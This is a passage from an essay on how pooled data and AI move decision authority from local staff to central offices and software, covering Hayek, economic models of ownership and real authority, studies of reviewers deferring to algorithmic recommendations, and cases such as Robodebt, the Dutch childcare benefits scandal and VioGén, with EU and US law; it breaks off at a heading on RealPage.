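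A new kind of product can also make an old data advantage less important. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described generative AI as a serious new threat to search engines that had emerged only after the first trial over Google's monopoly. Tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots for information they used to find through search. OpenAI had built ChatGPT without anything like Google's click records. Chatbots still depend partly on the old data, however, because they often need a search index to answer questions about recent events.

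These substitutes help a developer learn a general rule, such as how to rank web pages or which loan applicants tend to default, but none of them can supply a missing fact about a particular person. A synthetic payroll file can help train a model to predict who meets a work requirement, but it can't show how many hours Dana worked last week. Distilling a competitor's model wouldn't reveal her hours either, unless the competitor's system looked up her record to answer. A company that wanted to replace The Work Number could probably build or copy the software fairly quickly. It would then have to persuade millions of employers to send it their payroll data, and some of the payroll companies that handle those records have already sold Equifax exclusive rights.

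## How pooled data moves decisions to the centre

Equifax can collect payroll records from millions of employers because hours and wages fit into a table. Much of what people know about their own work does not fit into a table, and economists have long treated this as a reason to let those people make the decisions. This reason becomes weaker if AI can turn more of their knowledge into data.

### Knowledge on the spot

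The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for local decisions in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning. He accepted that a panel of experts might hold most of the scientific knowledge an economy needs, but argued that people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities.

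Hayek thought nobody could send this knowledge to a planner as statistics. Statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. So the planner must leave the decision to what he called the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, but prices supply most of it. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and its users economise without needing to know why.

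The argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) depends on the claim that very capable AI loosens two limits: how much local knowledge people can send to a central office, and how much of it the office can process.

### Two managers and a headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running cafés in a chain. A manager can put extra effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can put effort into a better supply system. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list in advance everything that will be worth learning. The parties therefore make the effort first and bargain over the profits afterwards.

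Ownership matters because it affects the bargaining. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if talks with the chain break down, but a manager whose café belongs to headquarters cannot. The owner therefore keeps more of the benefit of anything she learns, which gives her more reason to learn it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profits with a standard formula, the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. With headquarters and two managers, there are six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, because the two managers cannot team up without headquarters. In one order, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last.

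Suppose an extra hour of learning is worth $60 when the manager works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. Two numbers determine her incentive. The first, α, is the share of the $60 she could achieve alone. The second, λ, is how many times more the hour is worth if headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by moving stock between them.

If she owns her café, the hour brings her a sixth of $60, or $10, from working with headquarters, plus half of α × $60, or $30α, from being able to work alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses the second amount, but the first rises to $10λ. Her payment for the cases in which all three work together is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if 10λ > 10 + 30α, or

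λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If the condition holds, everyone else does too, and the total surplus is higher.

With α = 0.1, λ must exceed 1.3, so a λ of 1.5 is enough. The manager gets $15 for her extra hour under central ownership and $13 under her own. With α = 0.3, λ must exceed 1.9, and she gets $15 under central ownership but $19 under her own. In the second case, she would learn less if headquarters owned her café, but headquarters would invest more. We can't tell from the condition which effect is larger, so it doesn't prove that local ownership is better.

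All of this assumes that headquarters can obtain the knowledge needed to run the cafés. To bring in Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume instead that only a café's manager can hold its local knowledge, and that the café is useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when it works with the first manager alone, because only the second manager knows how to run it. In the example with α = 0.1, a manager would get $10 under central ownership and still $13 if she owned her café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better however large the gains from coordination might have been.

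### How codification changes the result

Codification means turning what people know from experience into records or model weights that someone can copy and own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI does this. It makes documents searchable, learns skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person knew. A manager at a café chain may know from experience that rain on a Friday reduces lunch sales. A model trained on till receipts and weather records could learn the same thing for every café in the chain.

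Once headquarters can obtain this knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. The manager also loses bargaining power. Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that people with indispensable knowledge in their heads can command higher pay and a voice in decisions, but that codified knowledge is easy to transfer and concentrate.

Codifying knowledge makes central ownership workable, but not always best. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented a simpler version of the model, with one entrepreneur and a headquarters, in workshop slides under the same title. In this version, when the knowledge is transferable, either may be the better owner, depending on whose investment matters more.

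The second limit is processing capacity. Suppose there are N managers, but headquarters can handle only K of their cafés at a time. Assuming that the managers are alike, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 21 cafés with α = 0.1, λ must exceed 3.33 if headquarters can handle only seven cafés, but only 1.11 if it can handle all 21. With λ = 1.5, the condition holds once headquarters can handle at least 16. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, K, because a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and look up further records as needed.

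A larger surplus can leave local people worse off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example of a wholesaler and a retailer who split a shop's revenue equally because each knows something the other needs. Each gets only half the benefit of any extra effort, so both limit their effort. Scaled to dollars, the shop takes in $80,000, and each party receives $40,000 for effort that costs $10,000, for a gain of $30,000.

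The wholesaler then acquires sensors and software that predict local demand as well as the retailer can. It no longer has to bargain, and it hires the retailer to do the efficient amount of work. Revenue doubles to $160,000. The combined gain rises from $60,000 to $80,000, and the wholesaler receives the whole $80,000. The retailer is still paid $40,000, but its work now costs it the same amount.

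Neither model includes the people the decisions affect, such as customers. Both also fit public agencies poorly, since a state and its caseworkers do not bargain over profits from Dana's Medicaid claim. But the same change in who holds the knowledge can happen there. A caseworker who once knew the local employers may now see only a score, and leaving her name on the decision does not by itself restore her influence.

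### Early evidence from retailing

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples come from shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to forecast how many customers each store would have. It prescribed when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

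Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a computer system was generating replenishment orders for each store. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

National figures fit the same pattern. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across the economy, firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown, more in sales than in number of employees.

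These figures are weaker evidence than the two company histories, because market share does not show who makes decisions inside a firm. A chain could double its sales while giving store managers more freedom. Cheap imports and out-of-town shopping also helped large chains, and most of the growth came before modern AI. The review's one example of AI running a business is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model managed a small shop, made some absurd choices and failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call for research on whether firms that adopt AI then centralise decisions.

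Decisions can also move to the centre when local decision-makers go out of business. Brynjolfsson and Benzell describe Independence, Iowa, where a new Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year. Total retail sales in the town rose by only $2.1 million, so most of Walmart's sales probably replaced those of other shops. About a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years. Their owners had decided what to stock, while Walmart's headquarters decided for the store that replaced them.

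### Goldfarb's reply

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argues that the same technology could push decisions outwards. He points out that headquarters has know-how too. In a franchise, the hard-to-explain skills are often in marketing and supply chains, while many local tasks are already codified in the franchise manual. If AI codifies what headquarters knows, the café manager may no longer need headquarters.

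AI also lets one person do work that once needed a department. Goldfarb cites a field experiment on product innovation in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. Online platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers payment, logistics and analysis tools while leaving them to decide what to sell. Access to AI may also spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI.

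Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they expect central ownership to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot. In their model, Goldfarb's café owner has a higher α. If AI raises α from 0.1 to 0.5, λ must exceed 2.5 instead of 1.3 for central ownership to pass the test.

How far α rises depends on data as well as on AI. An independent grocer can subscribe to the same language model as Walmart, but the subscription doesn't include Walmart's sales records from thousands of stores. Goldfarb's argument is stronger for tasks that depend mainly on general skill, such as writing advertisements or planning a menu, than for tasks that need many current private records. A platform can also limit the independence it gives. Sellers on Amazon choose their own products and prices, but Amazon decides how prominently to show each product.

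### Knowledge that markets create

Followers of Hayek object more fundamentally that some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek compared markets to sporting events, which would be pointless if everyone already knew who would win. A business that tries selling a new product at a given price finds out whether people want it, and nobody could have collected that fact beforehand.

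Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay that criticises Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by name, uses the Sony Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. More survey data would not have helped, because the demand depended partly on the product's existence.

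Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, applies the objection to firms. He argues that AI helps managers process information but cannot supply knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation. A company can plan internally because outside markets price what it buys and sells, and AI does not change this. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI is unlikely to accurately predict systems whose parts influence one another. The AI company Thinking Machines has also cited Hayek against collecting knowledge for "a centralized intelligence", according to DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek.

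The objection is strong against a planner who would replace the whole market, but much weaker against a large company that centralises its own decisions while competing with others, which is the case Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model. Such a company can try a new product in 50 stores and learn from the result faster than an independent shop could. The Walkman example also fits a centralised firm fairly well, since Morita led a large company and overruled his subordinates.

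*AI won't fix central planning* also argues that someone has to decide what to record before a model can learn from it, and this point does apply inside organisations. A bank might give a model the borrower's accounts and the transcript of a loan meeting, but leave out the hesitation that made an experienced manager suspicious. If the bank then removes the manager's discretion, it may never find out what the data lacked. More sensors can capture some of what is missing, but someone still has to notice that it is missing.

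### Formal and real authority

In the café model, decisions move because ownership moves, but they can also move while every title and contract stays the same. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard model of how this happens. Its "real authority" is the same as operational authority.

A principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a division manager, recommends one. At first all the projects look alike to them, and at least one would be disastrous. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing.

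An informed principal picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the recommendation, which gives the agent real authority. She does so even though the agent may have different interests, because the agent's favourite project is still good for her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

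To apply this to a decision system, treat the system as the agent. Software has no interests, so the agent's favourite becomes whichever option scores highest on the objective that the developer or customer chose. If the overseers are informed in a share E of cases and the system in a share e, the system decides

(1 − E)e

With E = 0.05 and e = 0.9, the system decides 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent, of cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the overseers have the right to decide all of them but decide 500, while the system decides 8,550. The other 950 wait because neither has the necessary information.

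The multiplication assumes that overseers are equally likely to be informed about cases the system can assess and cases it can't. If they are informed only about cases it can assess, the system's share is 85 percent. If they concentrate on cases it can't assess, its share is 90 percent, although their time is then better spent.

In this model, two offices can have the same acceptance rate and very different amounts of control. Overseers reject a recommendation only when they are informed and disagree with it. In one office, they might be informed in 5 percent of cases and, when informed, disagree with 20 percent of recommendations, so they reject 1 percent overall. In a second office, they might be informed in every case and disagree with 1 percent, so they also reject 1 percent. The second office controls its decisions, while the first accepts nearly all the recommendations it would reject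 if informed.

An auditor could tell the two offices apart by having experts thoroughly investigate a random sample of accepted recommendations. Researchers can also run experiments in which they plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### When the result fails

The formula no longer holds if an uninformed overseer has a better option than accepting. Dana's caseworker could leave her coverage in place and ask for her pay slips. If wrongly ending coverage does much more harm than continuing it for another month, this is the sensible choice whenever the caseworker can't tell whether the software is right. An agency can make this the rule, so that the system can no longer end coverage in doubtful cases.

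Overseers can also demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed principal may refuse to approve any proposal until the agent shows that it is not harmful. This works only if she can verify what the agent shows her. A caseworker could insist on seeing the payroll dates behind Dana's 60 hours, and would then notice that the last week was missing. A confidence score from the same software would not help, because she couldn't check it.

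Real overseers are rarely fully informed or completely ignorant. A caseworker may suspect that a recommendation is wrong without knowing the right answer, and send the file to a colleague. A single value of E cannot represent this kind of partial control.

E and e, the probabilities that the principal and the agent become informed, can also change. In the model, the principal's gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − ae, where a is the share of her best possible result that she gets, on average, from the agent's preferred option. With a = 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this gain from 60 to 28 percent of the best result. Overseers therefore have less reason to check a better system, even if their interests differ from the developer's as much as before.

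Workload has a similar effect. An overseer who can properly investigate 20 cases a day is informed about 20 percent of her cases if she receives 100, and 5 percent if she receives 400. With e = 0.9, the larger workload raises the system's share of decisions from 72 to 85.5 percent. Urgency also reduces E, because investigating delays the decision.

Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in an overloaded boss. A subordinate who expects the boss to interfere will put less effort into finding good projects, so a boss who is too busy to interfere may get better proposals. This argument is much weaker for software, which does not lose motivation when someone checks its output. The developer might invest less in a system whose recommendations customers often reject, but a customer can address that by contract more easily than a boss can contract for a subordinate's initiative.

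The model implies that the better informed a software supplier is, the less reason it has to help an agency check its recommendations, unless their interests are very close. When the principal can overrule the agent, the agent gains from helping her investigate only if her preferred choice would give the agent, on average, more than a share e of the benefit of getting its own way. With e = 0.9, her choice would have to give the agent more than 90 percent of that benefit. An agency can require disclosure in its contract, a possibility that Aghion and Tirole leave out.

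A principal can also take back authority after a decision, by letting an agent act without approval and stepping in only if the decision turns out to do more harm than reversing it would. Dana's right to appeal works partly like this, except that she has to start the process and bears any harm caused by the wait.

Pooled data can strengthen different parties, depending on who can use it. Suppose a chain's headquarters has the right to make every local decision but is informed about only 10 percent of them, while its managers are informed about 90 percent. The managers decide when only they are informed, which is the case for 81 percent of decisions. If sales data and AI inform headquarters about 80 percent, the managers decide only 18 percent, although their job descriptions have not changed.

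A public agency's pooled data may belong to a contractor. Better data then makes the contractor better informed but not the agency, and control moves away from the officials who remain legally responsible. An agency that holds the data and employs people who understand it can become better informed itself. Texas's utility commission was able to overrule ERCOT's pricing software in February 2021 because it could see both the prices and the shortage they failed to reflect.

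## Reviewers, disclosure and courts as checks on automated decisions

The Texas commission had expert staff, live data and a single price to examine, while Dana's caseworker has a few minutes, an incomplete payroll report and a queue of other files. If she misses the error, an auditor or a journalist may still discover that the software miscounts recent hours, but if nobody does, Dana has to appeal.

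### How review turns into approval

Lack of time can make review a formality even without AI. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, most of them against people who never responded to the lawsuit. Its staff attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) rechecked 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4 percent should have failed outright, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent needed corrections before approval. Their checkers took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace the court would need some 7,000 hours of work a year instead of 2,000, which would require roughly three more full-time employees.

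A hurried reviewer can easily accept whatever the software recommends. From 2014, software in Polish job centres used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could reject the software's choice, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider the decision properly. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it.

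Experiments with planted errors suggest how often reviewers accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and very experienced readers' from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. No hospital would knowingly keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time, so these figures indicate how readers react to bad advice rather than how many patients it harms.

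*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that AI advice improved average results. Under time pressure, however, participants relied on the advice more, and wrong advice seemed to do more damage.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five job candidates for interview, with four minutes for each choice. Without recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. The hiring was hypothetical, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might assess the candidates more carefully.

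Professionals with money at stake followed the AI much less. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, whose pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. The AI still changed whom they chose. They tended to favour women without it, but favoured men when they used a version that took gender and nationality into account, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Frequent disagreement with a system is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching its errors.

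Reviewers also think about who will get the blame. Kentucky judges could already see a defendant's predicted risk when, in June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges sharing the blame with the official advice they followed if a defendant is arrested again. The data fit this explanation but cannot establish the judges' motives. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found a similar pattern with recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow these recommendations just before the vote, then returned to normal. Defendants'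 misconduct changed little.

The default outcome when a reviewer does nothing also matters. Police in Spain question women who report violence by a partner and enter the answers into a program called VioGén, which rates the risk of another attack. Officers can raise the rating but accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure may be old, since AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces the same percentage to a 2014 study. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by current or former partners after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the victims had ratings of negligible or low risk. This does not show that officers would have done better alone. If most women receive low ratings, many victims will be among them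 even when the ratings are fairly accurate.

An agency can choose what happens when a check is unfinished. In an experiment that Worledge and colleagues ran after their audit, the website marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied when time ran out, which favours the creditor. A Medicaid agency could instead favour the recipient by keeping coverage in place until someone has finished checking.

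### When reviewers improve on the system

In that experiment, 66 law students reviewed debt cases, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26 percent less time per requirement. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For each recommendation, the assistant displayed the supporting sentence or table from the court file, so students could check an answer faster than they could have found it. This is the kind of verifiable evidence that Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal can demand. The evidence on the gravest errors is thin, because only 11 of the reviews involved a defect that should have defeated the claim. Students with the assistant rejected nine of them, and students without it rejected eight.

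The best field evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in this group. Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. In Grimon and Mills's simulations, investigating by score alone would probably have worked worse. Gaps between racial and income groups were also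 smaller when teams had the score, but the reductions were not statistically significant.

Dana's caseworker works under very different conditions from the social workers, who discussed each case together, could ignore the tool, and had information it lacked. The tool gave them a prediction but did not recommend an action. Working conditions may explain much of the disagreement between studies, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that over-reliance varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

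Individual reviewers also differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events. In a trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Telling everyone to override more often would therefore probably make decisions worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases with known errors and, where managers count cases closed, making sure that overrides do not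 hurt reviewers' careers.

Human involvement can reduce errors but still leave many. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later concluded that 93 percent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of those that involved employees. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so employee involvement may not explain the whole difference.

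### What registers, audits and information requests reveal

Outsiders cannot question a system they do not know exists, so some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. The UK made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but it held only 33 records in January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In the Netherlands, the national Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found 5 percent of them in the public register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433, so the public had no impact assessment for those systems setting out, before launch, whom they could harm and how the agency would prevent it.

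Audits go further by testing how a system works. When the Dutch auditors examined nine government algorithms in 2022, only three met all their basic requirements. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, offered to audit VioGén internally, but Spain's government never accepted. Eticas instead audited the program from outside, with help from a foundation that works with survivors of domestic violence. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

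A New York City law requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but private employers have published few audits under it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The true compliance rate is unknown because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

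Freedom-of-information laws let people request what an agency has not published. The Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon used one to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules of the job-centre software, after a dispute that went to court. Jobseekers could then see how the software classified them, and some used the rules to game it. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) sent 42 requests about predictive software to public bodies in 23 US states. Only one supplied both the algorithm and details of how its developers had built it. Many public bodies had never obtained such records from their contractors, and some contractors claimed trade secrecy. Marciniak argues that employees similarly find it harder to contest a workplace decision if several contractors each hold part of the data, documentation and expertise.

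Courts can override a claim of secrecy. After Idaho adopted a new formula for the Medicaid budgets of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, support fell sharply for some of them. The state called the formula a trade secret until a federal judge ordered its disclosure. The claimants' lawyers then learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records as unusable and calculated the formula from the rest. The judge ruled the method unconstitutional in March 2016, in a suit the claimants had filed in January 2012.

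Agencies also withhold details, citing security. Spanish officials described VioGén's formula as simple but declined to give it to AlgorithmWatch. Such secrecy is easier to defend for the signals that trigger a fraud investigation than for the reasons behind a completed decision, because the person affected needs those reasons to respond.

The evidence an auditor needs may no longer exist. The database that showed 60 hours for Dana on April 2 would show 84 by the end of the month. Unless the agency or its contractor kept a copy of the first report, an auditor could rerun the software, get the right answer and miss the fault.

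### Whether software is easier to audit than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that automation can make unfair decisions easier to prove. A manager may not know her own reasons for a decision, and nobody can make her forget an applicant and judge the same application again under a different name. An auditor can run software on the same application as often as necessary, including with the name changed.

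Worledge and colleagues tested their legal assistant by running each of 155 cases eight times, replacing the defendant's name with names that people associate with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed between groups by less than one percentage point. Wilson and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to measure how race influenced human choices, and could estimate only the average influence, not what would have happened to a particular candidate.

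An automated benefits decision is probably easier to test than a caseworker's intuition if the auditor has the right version of the software, the records it used and permission to run it. But an audit of the software doesn't cover how people use it. Gaudeul and colleagues gave some professionals an AI that ignored gender and nationality. It reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals overrode it in favour of applicants they preferred.

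Another advantage of uniform rules is that someone who proves a rule wrong can correct every decision based on it, although that took more than four years in Australia.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the earnings people reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging would give her A$1,000 for every two weeks, so she would appear to have left A$13,000 unreported. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. The automated scheme could start that many cases in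 a week, and it left people to find old payslips themselves.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. His ruling cancelled one person's debt, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which removed the main reason for a ruling. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It then stopped relying on averaging alone and in 2020 announced refunds for 470,000 debts.

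In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded repayment of at least a year's benefits. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. The software was only part of the problem. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents by hand, and the demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law.

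Parents could appeal, but for years the highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment. It changed its position in October 2019, after a critical report by the national ombudsman, persistent questions from members of parliament, and investigations by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. Even then, some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out.

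| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful demands | 2015–2019 | About 2005–2019 |
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Outside official warning | Tribunal ruling, March 2017 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
| What forced a correction | A test case in the Federal Court | Journalists, members of parliament and the ombudsman |
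| Consequences | Refunds from 2020, settlements of A$112 million (2021) and A$475 million (2025) | Government resigned in January 2021, compensation of at least €30,000 per family |

In both Australia and the Netherlands, more than two years passed between the outside warning and the correction. Nobody who reviewed an individual file stopped either practice. Australia's tribunal identified the legal error but had no power over the scheme as a whole. The Dutch court did have that power, but it supported the tax authority's position for years.

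Several checks together ended Poland's job-centre scheme after about five years. Panoptykon obtained the rules, and state auditors found the scheme ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against the government in 2018 on the fairly narrow ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the software could use. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

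### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them and are based solely on automated processing. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits them and includes safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

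A company might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives the score "draws strongly" on it. In effect, the court looked past the lender's formal authority to who held operational authority. Lawyers may still disagree about how much influence a score must have for the ruling to apply.

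A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

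The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Developers must document these systems and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. Organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, and the Act mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but the public cannot see the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control.

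These duties were due in August 2026 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or benefits, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment has postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Users must generally keep logs for at least six months. That would be long enough for a prompt appeal, but in a case like Robodebt, the six months would have run out for most of the necessary evidence before the test case began.

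The United States has no general federal equivalent to Article 22 of the GDPR. People rely instead on the constitutional right to due process and on laws for particular fields. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Under Medicaid rules, recipients can usually keep their coverage during an appeal if they request a hearing before it ends. Those who request one later may have to wait without coverage, though the state normally has to decide within 90 days. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the rejection, whether or not they used an algorithm.

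A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its impact, keep it under human oversight and provide a way to appeal, although an agency can grant itself waivers. The memorandum does not bind the state agencies that run Medicaid.

California has gone further for private companies. From January 1, 2027, its privacy rules require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, to notify people and explain the process on request. They must also let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human reviewer. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can avoid them only if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Dana's caseworker, who saw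 only a total and had no payroll dates, might well fail that test, but the rules do not cover government agencies.

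## Private decision systems that many firms share

California's new rules apply to each company and its human reviewer separately, but many companies rent a decision system from the same vendor. Typically, clients send private records to the vendor, which may combine records from competing firms. The vendor's software then recommends an action to each client. The renter or patient affected sees the rent or the refusal letter, but not the recommendation or the data behind it. New clients bring new records, so the vendor can benefit from a data feedback loop even if each client is small.

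Careful review can't show a firm whether a shared vendor's recommendation depends on what its competitors will do. A property manager may correctly conclude that a recommended rent is good for her building, but she can't tell whether the figure assumes that the building across the street will also charge more.

### RealPage and apartment rents

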